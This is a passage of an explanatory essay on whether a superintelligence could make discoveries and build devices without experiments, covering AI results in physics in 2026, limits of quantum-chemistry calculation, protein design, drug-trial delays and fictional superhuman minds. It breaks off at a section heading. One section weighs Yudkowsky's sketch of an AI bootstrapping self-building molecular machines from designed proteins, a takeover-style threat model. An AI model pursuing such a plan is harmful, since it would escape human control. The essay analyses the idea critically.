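There is also much less old text than new. Researchers in Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models for studying history, on about 80 billion tokens of dated text, with the earliest cut-off in 1913. Large modern models are trained on more than ten trillion tokens. A model limited to old texts might fail only because it had too little training data. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, so one failure would reveal little about what a superintelligence could do. A success without leaks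 or hints would be much more informative, because it would show that a machine could find the theory using only the evidence of the time.

### What AI has contributed to physics in 2026

Current models are very good at calculating what known theories imply. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues built TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 research problems with unpublished solutions, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models solved about 60% in preliminary tests in September. When the full set was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90%. When it was asked to find its mistakes, its response was that the official answers were wrong, and the physicists found that it was right. It had solved 49 of the 50, and the one it missed was something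 of a trick question. Each correct answer took one prompt and cost less than three dollars.

Raju does not plan a second edition, because people gave him the hardest problems they could. The models could not have memorised the answers, so the test deals with leakage well. However, each problem had a definite answer that followed from an existing theory, and a person had chosen the question.

AI has also produced results that were new to physicists. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (February 2026) describes a formula for a type of interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Many physicists had expected this type of interaction never to occur, but it can under special conditions. Researchers worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand and got long expressions. GPT-5.2 simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula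 for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model then proved. Anthropic (2026), a February review of AI research, describes the division of labour as people identifying the problem and models simplifying and generalising.

The physics result that OpenAI announced on 26 October concerns Yang-Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954. Theories of this type describe every fundamental force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a physicist's blog post, explains that physicists use the theory successfully through well-tested approximations and simulations. But nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory behind those approximations makes mathematical sense.

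OpenAI's AI proved this for pure Yang-Mills theory, which describes force-carrying fields without any matter. Antipov (2026) outlines the method in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*. The proof first divides space and time into a grid of tiny cells, where the theory is easier to define. It then shrinks the cells towards zero and shows that the theory approaches a well-behaved limit. Earlier attempts had failed at this second step. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

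Lean has checked the proof, but a computer can't check whether its definitions describe the intended theory. OpenAI therefore asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to lead a committee of five physicists. The committee's statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang-Mills. The committee wrote stricter tests, and the construction passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on.

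| Part of the problem | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pure Yang-Mills theory exists | Proved in Lean, and the committee confirmed that it is the right theory |
| The mass gap, a minimum energy for any disturbance of the field | Open |
| The theory has only one limit as the volume of space becomes infinite | Not established |
| OpenAI's further results, including one on the theory of quarks and gluons | Released, but the committee had not yet assessed them |

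The proof of the mass gap would complete the solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Committee members used an OpenAI model to help study the proof, but by mid-November they still did not fully understand it.

This is a major achievement in mathematical physics, but the AI did not discover a law of nature. The theory was 72 years old, and experiments had already confirmed its predictions. The same applies to OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids. As Quanta Magazine explains, the question was whether a solution can develop a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. The proof shows that it can, but a real fluid is made of molecules, so the equations stop describing it before that happens.

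As of 4 December, AI had not led any major discovery in physics, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). The number of papers in high-energy theory had risen by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. Huxiu suggests that AI does best where its results can be checked, for example by the proof checker Lean or a second calculation. Quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, has no such check. An AI can propose consistent theories, but the machines needed to observe their effects are far beyond present technology. More intelligence could help find a cheaper experiment, if one exists, but someone would still have to run it to test the theories.

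### Whether language models can think of new hypotheses

Lack of data may not be the only obstacle. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of getting from experience to new axioms. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction derives consequences from given premises. Induction finds general patterns in many examples. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising, as when a doctor thinks of a disease that would explain a patient's symptoms.

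Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. Newton's theory fitted almost all the data, so a system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. It might have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet. Deduction would have needed the equivalence principle as a premise, and Einstein found that principle by imagining what a person would feel while falling or standing in an accelerating box. Zahavy concludes that a language model could not make the same leap, because it has only text and no experience of falling.

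He concedes that a language model could do much of the work in the other steps. It could notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly, conflicts with theories in which nothing does. He says it could also plausibly derive the equations if it had Einstein's assumptions, and could find errors like the one that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two or three years. GPT-6 Astra's corrections to the answers in TheoPhysEval seem to support his claim about finding errors.

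The physics results of 2026 do not refute the main claim. The Yang-Mills proof and the TheoPhysEval answers are deductions from existing theories. The gluon formula is closer to a counterexample, because GPT-5.2 guessed a general rule from a few cases. But the rule described consequences of a known theory, and it was fairly clear from the cases what needed explaining.

One of the argument's weaker steps is the claim that a model without bodily experience could not reach the equivalence principle. The principle rests on the surprising fact that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, which physicists had described in print for two centuries before Einstein. A system that searched the literature for unexplained coincidences could have found this fact. Einstein reached the principle by imagining a fall, but that doesn't show this is the only way to reach it.

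The claim that language models cannot do abduction is also doubtful. Zahavy accepts that puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark require abduction, since the solver has to guess a hidden rule from two to five examples of a changed grid. Language models now solve most of the puzzles in the benchmark's first version. He replies that Einstein also had to invent the situation that needed explaining, whereas the puzzles supply it. That difference is real, but it concerns choosing good questions, and nobody has shown that a model trained on text can't learn to do that.

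Zahavy cites Vafa's orbit model as evidence that networks find shortcuts instead of laws. The later success with a short memory weakens that evidence, although people decided what to change. None of the tests so far has required a machine to notice by itself that an accepted theory needed replacing, choose the observations that mattered and find the new law.

Even if the argument is right about language models, it would not apply to every superintelligence. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds where they can act and see what happens, for example by cutting the cable of a lift. He mentions Genie, a DeepMind system that generates environments an agent can control. Such a simulation contains only the physics that came from its training data or its designers, so an agent could use it to think of a new principle but would still need to test that principle in the real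 world.

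## Whether calculation can replace experiments in chemistry and engineering

An agent that knows the laws of physics still has to work out what they imply for a particular drug, battery or machine. If it could do this by calculation alone, it could skip most experiments. The computational physicist titotal argues that these calculations often take too long.

titotal's main example is the *band gap* of a solid, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), and it is about 1.1 eV for silicon and 5.5 eV for diamond.

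### Why nobody solves the equation exactly

In principle, the band gap follows from the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known since 1926. The equation's solution, the wavefunction, gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

Suppose a computer divides a small region into ten steps in each direction, which makes 1,000 points. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers. Describing two takes 1,000 × 1,000, because electrons repel each other, so the position of one affects where the other is likely to be. For N electrons the total is 10^(3N). The repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so its wavefunction would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

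Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the wavefunction with the average density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers in this example. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that DFT would be exact if one term were known. That term describes the subtler ways electrons affect one another, and chemists choose from hundreds of approximations to it. GW, a method that requires more computation, calculates how the surrounding electrons respond when one is added or removed.

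The time for a simple DFT calculation grows as N^3 and for GW as N^4. titotal illustrates the difference with a 128-core computer that needs one minute for a DFT calculation on 100 electrons:

| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The simplest DFT calculations often get band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. In the 2006 comparison that titotal cites, the best GW calculations were much closer, but still missed the measured value by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that no existing method can calculate the band gap of every material to within 1%.

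### How accurate the calculations have become

*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) tested newer versions of GW against measured band gaps. The best version had an average error of about 0.3 eV, or 15% for a material with a gap of 2 eV. The project used several million hours of processor time, and calculations with the best version finished for only 101 of 171 simple crystals. The method ignores the vibration of the atoms, which lowers diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV. The best version's result for diamond was still only 2.5% too high, partly because another error happened to cancel most of this one.

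Sometimes the error was in the experiment. For beryllium selenide, the calculation gave a band gap of 3.98 eV, while the reference experiment gave 5.5 eV. A later experiment found 3.8 ± 0.2 eV, and Großmann and colleagues argue that the earlier one had measured a different, larger gap in the same material.

Machine learning can improve predictions with less computation. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, trained neural networks on the measured bandgaps of 752 materials to predict the error in a quick DFT calculation. On 132 test materials, the correction reduced the average error from 1.13 to 0.41 eV, compared with 0.28 eV for a GW method that takes about a thousand times as much computation. Some of the test materials were also in the training data, and the error on the others was 0.48 eV.

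The corrected calculations are accurate enough to shorten a list of candidates but not to replace measurement. Of 73 materials whose measured band gaps lie in the best range for solar cells, the calculations put only 31 in that range.

These data also suggest that 1% is an odd standard. When Carvalho and colleagues compared repeated measurements of the same material, the highest and lowest typically differed by 0.20 eV, about 9% of a typical gap. Some of this variation comes from differences between samples. As titotal points out, even an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation would not give the band gap of a particular lump of silicon unless somebody knew its impurities, temperature and pressure.

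For small molecules, calculation now competes with experiment. In *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation*, Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to represent the wavefunction and adjusted it to minimize the energy, without laboratory data. For molecules of up to 12 atoms, the energies were within about 1 kilojoule per mole of the best reference values, which is as precise as the experiments. The calculation did better than experiment for a rearrangement of cyclobutadiene, where experiments had shown only that the energy barrier lies between 1.6 and 10 kilocalories per mole, and the calculation gave 9.2.

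The computing time grew roughly as the number of electrons to the power 5.2, so ten times as many electrons would take about 160,000 times as long. This growth is still far slower than exponential, but nobody knows whether the trend continues for much larger molecules. It is also hard to know when such a calculation has succeeded. The calculated energy can't fall below the true one, so a lower result is always better, but *Scaling universal Fermi network toward ground states* (2026) notes that the remaining distance to the exact answer is generally unknown.

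Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, explain why near-exact answers can be feasible to compute even though the general problem is intractable. The proofs of intractability concern the worst cases, as they do for NP-hard problems. Real molecules have regularities that a neural network can learn. For example, distant parts of a molecule barely affect each other. An agent designing something new can also choose materials that are easy to calculate, whereas titotal's test requires a method that works for any material.

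Researchers are also using machine learning to approximate the unknown term in DFT. Luise and colleagues trained a model called Skala on about 80,000 energies they had computed with slower, more accurate methods. Skala predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms with errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for chemical accuracy, and requires about as much computation as ordinary DFT.

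Skala does not yet handle crystals. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (Abdallah, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that does, and tests it on a well-known puzzle. Standard approximations predict that carbon monoxide settles in the hollows between the atoms of a platinum surface, but experiments show that it sits on top of an atom. The new model predicted the correct position even when trained without any data on platinum metal or its surfaces.

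Small errors in energy can ruin a prediction of a reaction's rate, because the rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier E, as e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the rate about fivefold. Abdallah and colleagues report that different versions of DFT can disagree a hundredfold about how fast a catalyst makes ammonia. An error of 0.28 eV in the barrier is enough to cause a hundredfold difference at 430°C, roughly the temperature of an ammonia plant.

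### Protein structure and the data behind it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory is expensive and often slow. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as experiments could find them. People used to cite protein folding as a problem that even a superintelligence might not solve without an enormous computer. The review *Structural biology* reports that a public database now holds about 200 million of AlphaFold2's predictions.

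AlphaFold2 learned to predict these shapes by training on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures found by experiment, rather than by calculating them from the Schrödinger equation. The archive held more than 170,000 structures when DeepMind developed the program, although it trained only on those released by 30 April 2018. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* traces the collection back to the mid-1950s. According to an analysis that Sargsyan and Hsu cite, AlphaFold2 works so well partly because the archive already contained nearly all the basic shapes that sections of a protein take.

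AlphaFold2 replaced many experiments with calculation, but it relied on data from some sixty years of earlier experiments. A superintelligence might need less data, but nobody has shown that it could do without any. In fields with no such archive, someone may have to build one before calculation can replace experiments.

In CASP, a contest held every two years, researchers predict molecular structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) reports that early contests tested whether the methods were useful at all, while recent ones mostly test "how near we are to not needing experiments". That depends on the task. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* found much lower accuracy for molecules that take more than one shape, which matters because many proteins work by changing shape.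 Predictions of how tightly a drug would bind to a protein were also unreliable in that round.

*AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes how experimenters use AlphaFold's predictions to find protein structures faster in the laboratory, and how new laboratory results show where those predictions fail.

### Testing aircraft

Aircraft design shows how far calculation can go in a field with well-understood physics and decades of data. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Computer simulations of airflow had replaced most of the other wind tunnel tests.

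Manufacturers still test the finished structure. In 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 on the ground until one broke. The rules required the wing to survive 150% of the highest load expected in service, and it failed at about 145%, so Airbus strengthened it.

The calculation was wrong by only about 3%. If the engineers had made the wing 10% stronger than they thought necessary, it would have passed the first time, but the aircraft would have been heavier. A designer who can accept wide safety margins therefore needs fewer tests.

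### Does physics allow molecular nanotechnology?

The most contested case is molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that machines the size of large molecules could build objects by moving reactive molecules to exact positions, where they would bond. He called these machines assemblers and said some could copy themselves. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he supported the idea with calculations based on known physics.

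Heat makes every small part jiggle. A part held in place with stiffness s typically strays by √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, that is 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so an arm this stiff could aim at one atom without hitting the next.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that such assemblers could never work. He had two objections:

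- **Fat fingers.** Controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, not just one. An assembler would need many tiny fingers, which are themselves made of atoms, and there is no room for them.
- **Sticky fingers.** An atom would often bond to the finger that held it, and the finger could not let go.

Drexler replied that an assembler would bring together whole molecules that react in the right way through ordinary chemistry, and that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following genetic instructions.

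In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together rarely produces the desired product. He thought the reaction needed something like an enzyme to guide it, and that enzymes needed water, in which nobody could make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said machines working without water could guide reactions mechanically.

Experiments support parts of both positions. Scientists have used the fine tip of a scanning microscope to move single atoms and to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a chosen iron atom, so it is possible to guide a reaction by positioning the molecules. But they worked slowly, a few atoms at a time, on very cold surfaces in a vacuum. A 2006 review by the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of products that this kind of manufacturing could make, its speed, or its error rate.

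Physics allows molecular machines that copy themselves, since living cells do this. No known law forbids the stronger machines Drexler proposed, but nobody has built one, and his calculations do not show that every reaction they would need exists.

### Designing a device without trial and error

Even if such machines are possible, a superintelligence might not be able to design one without testing it. Yudkowsky has suggested that it could design proteins that assemble into a simple first machine, which would then build better ones. He cites AlphaFold2 as a warning to people who thought the first step was too hard.

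titotal thinks that predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a working factory out of proteins. The designer would also need to know how each part moves, reacts and carries signals. Each of these predictions uses approximations, and the next prediction builds on their errors. titotal puts the chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan cannot be calculated in practice above 99%, but offers this as a personal guess, and has not calculated the difficulty of any step.

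Defenders of Yudkowsky's view reply that a superintelligent designer would not have to predict how every molecule behaves, because it could pick the few that behave most predictably and leave wide margins for error, as an aircraft designer could. They add that it needs only one working design and may think of many that people would not.

Some evidence comes from simpler devices. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of the designs worked when the researchers first made them, depending on the target, with an average of nearly half. Ten years earlier, researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find one that worked.

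Suppose a machine needs ten parts and each design has an even chance of working. If the designer makes one version of each part, the chance that all ten work is 1 in 1,024. If it makes 20 versions of each and tests all 200 at the same time, the chance of finding a working version of every part is over 99.99%. So a single round of testing can make up for a lot of uncertainty, but succeeding without any test is very difficult.

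This sum treats the parts as independent. In a real machine they would also have to work together, and a fault might appear only after assembly, so the designer would probably need several rounds of testing. The evidence favours titotal's view that a complex new device would not work without any testing. It is much weaker on how many rounds a superintelligence would need, which determines how long the work would take.

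### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei approaches the same problem in economic terms, arguing that extra intelligence is worth little when something else is in short supply. An air force with plenty of pilots but no spare planes, for example, gains little from hiring another pilot. His list of limiting factors includes physical laws and human constraints, but he sees the main obstacles in biology as the speed of the outside world, a lack of data and complexity. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Biologists have plenty of data, but little of it isolates one effect from the thousands of others in a cell.

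Amodei guesses that AI could make major discoveries in biology ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He bases this partly on the fact that few people make the most important discoveries, and often make several, which suggests that talent is scarce. He is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

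If a fraction w of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the project takes w + (1 − w)/s of its original time. If half the time is waiting, the project can at most double its speed, however large s is. A tenfold gain is possible only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time now, or if AI can shorten the experiments, run more of them at once or avoid some of them.

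*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, asks how anyone can be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects AI to find new experimental methods, such as tests on cells that replace tests on animals. The two differ mainly on how much a mind far beyond his "country of geniuses" would add, and neither offers measurements that would settle the question.

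### What automated laboratories have achieved

Automated laboratories give some idea of how much waiting an AI could remove. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a robotic system that makes tiny light-emitting crystals. Earlier systems mixed the ingredients, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish, and then measured the product. The new one keeps the mixture flowing and changing, and measures it every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same period.

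In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, while people prepared and loaded the chemicals. This reduced the cost by 40% compared with the previous best method.

A human team could hardly have tried so many mixtures by hand, but the reactions themselves ran no faster. The time savings came from running thousands of reactions at once and shortening the gaps between rounds. Both projects also used small, quick reactions whose results a machine could easily measure.

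Interpreting the results of experiments can be harder than running them. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, many of them supposedly new. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products and that none of them was new. Better software might have avoided those mistakes, so more intelligence could help with this problem.

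### A trial that has to follow patients for years

Tests on people are the clearest example of a delay that is hard to remove. Suppose 2% of a group develop a disease each year, and researchers give half the group a drug that may prevent it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect by the usual statistical standard, they need to see about 31/(ln h)² cases of the disease, where h is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it.

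| Effect of the drug | Cases needed | People needed in a five-year trial | People needed in a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 65 | 900 | 4,400 |
| Reduces the risk by a fifth | 630 | 7,000 | 35,000 |

A more effective drug needs a much smaller trial, which supports Amodei's claim that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Researchers can also save time by enrolling more people. In 2020 Moderna chose the design of its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing took most of the year. The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine enrolled about 43,000 people and recorded 170 cases in under four months. It produced a clear result that quickly because the disease was spreading fast and the vaccine worked very well.

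Enrolling more people does not shorten a drug trial if the benefit takes years to appear. Suppose a drug stops tumours from forming, and a tumour takes five years to grow large enough to detect. The treated and untreated groups will look the same for five years, whether the trial has a thousand people or a million. An AI that designed the drug in an afternoon would still have to wait five years to see whether it worked. If the drug failed and the AI then tried another, the total would be ten years.

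A superintelligent agent could test several drugs at once. If each of ten drugs had a 10% chance of working, testing them all in parallel five-year trials would give a 65% chance of finding at least one that worked. Testing them one after another could take 50 years.

The other way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner, such as a substance in the blood that predicts the disease. Amodei thinks a reliable measure of this kind may be the most important thing missing from research on ageing. But such measures can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

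A superintelligence with a much better model of the body might have foreseen those deaths. But to build and check that model, it would need data on what happens to people over many years. Hospitals have a lot of this data for existing drugs, but not for a kind of drug that nobody has taken.

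## Fictional superhuman minds as evidence

No superintelligence exists yet, so people who argue about one often borrow examples from novels and films. Humans invented those examples, and authors have long known how hard it is to write a mind much better than their own.

### Campbell's letter

In 1966 the American writer Vernor Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised with a computer. The natural sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once sent something similar to John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*. The forum entry *Vinge's Law* quotes Vinge's recollection of Campbell's reply, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

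Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also came to think that the problem went beyond fiction. He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that people trying to foresee a world run by greater minds are in the dog's position.

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To show what a brilliant general would do in a particular battle, the author has to come up with the plan.

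James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's claim "silly" in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025). Campbell had published stories about space travel and atomic bombs before either existed, and had already printed A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, a novel about superhumans.

But a writer can send people to the moon without designing a working rocket, because the reader only needs the journey. A writer can just as easily say that a genius solved a problem. Putting the solution on the page is harder, and most authors avoid it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* observes that in many stories of this kind readers have to take the intelligence "on trust". It finds the leaps of logic in another van Vogt novel often incomprehensible and, on the face of it, "rather silly".

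Harris has a better case when the improvement is small. In Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, genetic engineers create people who don't need sleep. Someone who gains eight hours a day has 50% more waking time, and an author can work out how that would affect a career or a school without having any superhuman thoughts.

### What an author can give a character

Speed is the easiest advantage to give a fictional superhuman mind. The novelist Larry Niven noted that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. If the author spent 500 hours on it and the character needs one second, the character thinks 1.8 million times faster, but the solution is still one that a person found in 500 hours.

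Knowledge is also easy to portray in fiction. An author today could write a convincing physicist who discovers the laws of electromagnetism in 1700, because James Clerk Maxwell and others have since worked them out.

Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters, which *Vinge's Law* quotes, describes three further tricks:

- The author can go back and plant a useful object or fact in an early chapter, while the character seems to improvise with whatever is at hand.
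- The author can choose only problems that the character is able to solve.
- The author can decide that a clever plan works. In real life many plans that seem excellent fail.

Yudkowsky says these tricks can make a character somewhat smarter than the effort the author put in, but that they still require effort. He complains that Hollywood tries to portray genius without any thinking. He advises writers to give characters problems that a reader could solve first from the same clues. In 2015 he applied this advice to his own novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He paused the story when the hero seemed certain to die and gave readers 60 hours to find a way out, or the book would end badly. They found one, so the problem was at least solvable by people who did not control the plot.

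In a story, the author decides whether a plan works the first time. This matters most when somebody uses the story as evidence, because many disputes about superintelligence are about how often plans that look good on paper work the first time.

### Sherlock Holmes and the drop of water

In *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Dr Watson reads a magazine article claiming that a logician could infer "the possibility of an Atlantic or a Niagara" from a drop of water. He calls the article rubbish, then learns that Holmes wrote it.

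Holmes defends it by explaining how he knew, when they first met, that Watson had been in Afghanistan. Watson looked like a doctor but held himself like a soldier, so he was an army doctor. His face was dark but his wrists were pale, so he had been somewhere hot. He looked ill and held his left arm stiffly, so he had suffered hardship and a wound. Holmes concludes that an English army doctor could have gone through all this only in Afghanistan.

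Each step is reasonable, but none is certain. A British army doctor could also have got a tan and a wound in Zululand, where Britain had fought a war in 1879. If Holmes needs five inferences and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. He is right because Arthur Conan Doyle chose Afghanistan first and then wrote the clues. (Doyle occasionally let him fail, as in "The Yellow Face".)

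Holmes says only that the logician could infer the *possibility* of a Niagara from a drop of water. Somebody who also knew about gravity and cliffs might well imagine a waterfall, but couldn't tell from the drop whether there is one between Lake Erie and Lake Ontario. As with general relativity and the falling apple, the logician could think of the possibility without having evidence for it.

### A genius who meets his equal

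The American writer Ted Chiang came about as close as anyone to writing the story Campbell rejected. In "Understand" (1991), Leon Greco nearly drowns, and doctors treat his brain damage with an experimental hormone, which repairs the damage and then keeps raising his intelligence. He learns physical skills in two or three attempts, escapes from the CIA and eventually watches his own mind at work.

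The anonymous *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* discuss why readers believe in Greco's superhuman intelligence, and point out that he never says anything Chiang could not have said. Greco says he has made discoveries in number theory and sociology but does not state them. He is writing a poem more complex than *Finnegans Wake*, but we never see a line of it. Chiang gives just enough detail to tantalise, because more would reveal that the character was written by someone of ordinary intelligence.

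The limit on what Greco can achieve is another patient, Reynolds, who has had the same treatment. Reynolds reveals himself by making five of Greco's stocks fall at once, and the companies' initials can be rearranged to spell "Greco". When they meet, Reynolds summarises a discovery in five words, which Chiang doesn't print. Greco tries to burst the blood vessels in Reynolds's brain, but Reynolds works out a defence within a second. Reynolds has also spent days planting cues in Greco's surroundings. When he says "Understand", Greco fits the cues together, and the resulting thought destroys Greco's mind.

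In Chiang's plot, each man has already dismissed every attack the other could foresee, so only an unforeseen one can succeed. That is a sensible point about conflict, but the plot gives no reason to think that a thought could kill anybody, because Chiang could make the weapon work simply by writing that it did.

### Lem's lecturer and Lem's message

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem wrote openly about people's inability to understand a superhuman mind, which other authors try to hide. In *Golem XIV*, the American military builds a series of computers to plan its wars. The fourteenth loses interest in war and lectures to scholars at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead. It has to simplify itself to talk to them, and eventually it stops talking. A more advanced machine, Honest Annie, never talks to people at all.

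Golem's lectures are impressive, but people can follow them. One of his main ideas is that living bodies exist to carry the genetic code from one generation to the next. Lem published that lecture in 1973, three years before Richard Dawkins made a similar idea famous in *The Selfish Gene*, so the idea was both good and within human reach. Golem also claims to have ideas that no human could grasp, but the only evidence for them is his word.

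In Lem's earlier novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), people face something they cannot understand. A stream of neutrinos arrives from space carrying a pattern that repeats about every 17 days. The American government assigns some 2,500 scientists to study it at an old nuclear test site in Nevada. They use a fragment of the pattern to make a strange substance, but never learn what the whole message means, or even whether anyone meant to send one.

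The people in Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" succeed where Lem's scientists fail, but the two groups receive very different data. Yudkowsky's people can test their theory on each new picture, while Lem's scientists keep receiving the same pattern, which gives them nothing new to test a theory on. Both outcomes are believable given the signal in each story. Judging which is more likely in reality would require knowing what a real signal contained.

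### A computer that controls physical law

Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he wrote in 1994 and published online in 2002, goes further than any of these. Prime Intellect is a computer whose chips use a newly discovered quantum effect. It works out the physics behind the effect and finds that it can rearrange matter at any distance. In one night it becomes able to heal everyone on Earth. It abolishes death and later rebuilds the universe in a form easier to run.

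Prime Intellect soon overcomes any law of nature that constrains it. Its limits come from its instructions, a version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. These forbid it to let a human come to harm, so it cannot allow anyone to die, including people who want to.

The novel vividly illustrates the gap between the known laws of physics and the actual laws. An agent might find a law we have missed and gain enormous power from it. But Williams puts the new effect inside ordinary computer chips, where Carroll's argument about everyday energies makes an undiscovered effect unlikely. Williams also gives the machine its crucial experimental result at the start.

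### Why fictional superminds lose

Science fiction may give the impression that superhuman minds usually meet a bad end. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, Chiang traces this pattern to J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which many regard as the first novel about such a mind. He explains that killing the character spares the author from having to depict what it would have done next.

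| Story | What stops the superhuman mind |
|---|---|
| *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) | The boy dies before he has done much |
| "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) | Further evolution undoes him before he can conquer humanity |
| *Seeds of Life* (1931) | The genius loses his powers before he can carry out his plans |
| *Odd John* (1935) | A colony of superhumans chooses to die rather than fight the world |
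| "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) | The operation that raised the hero's intelligence wears off |

In Vinge's *Zones of Thought* novels, the laws of nature limit how intelligent anything can be, and the limit is lower nearer the centre of the galaxy. Even an advanced AI loses much of its intelligence if it travels too far in. This let Vinge write about people and superintelligences in the same universe.

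These failures are therefore no evidence that real superintelligences would fail. The writers needed a plot they could write and readers could follow, and a mind that quietly got everything it wanted would not have given them one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar point about films. Few people would pay to watch humanity suddenly die out, even though that may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots.

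Chiang kept the superhuman minds offstage in "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000), a short story written as a journal article. In it, enhanced "metahumans" are so far ahead that ordinary scientists spend their careers interpreting the metahumans' research. Something a little like this happened in mathematics and physics in 2026, when experts spent weeks trying to understand AI-generated proofs that a computer had already checked. The story described such a situation well, but readers could not have learned from it whether or when one would occur.

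### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

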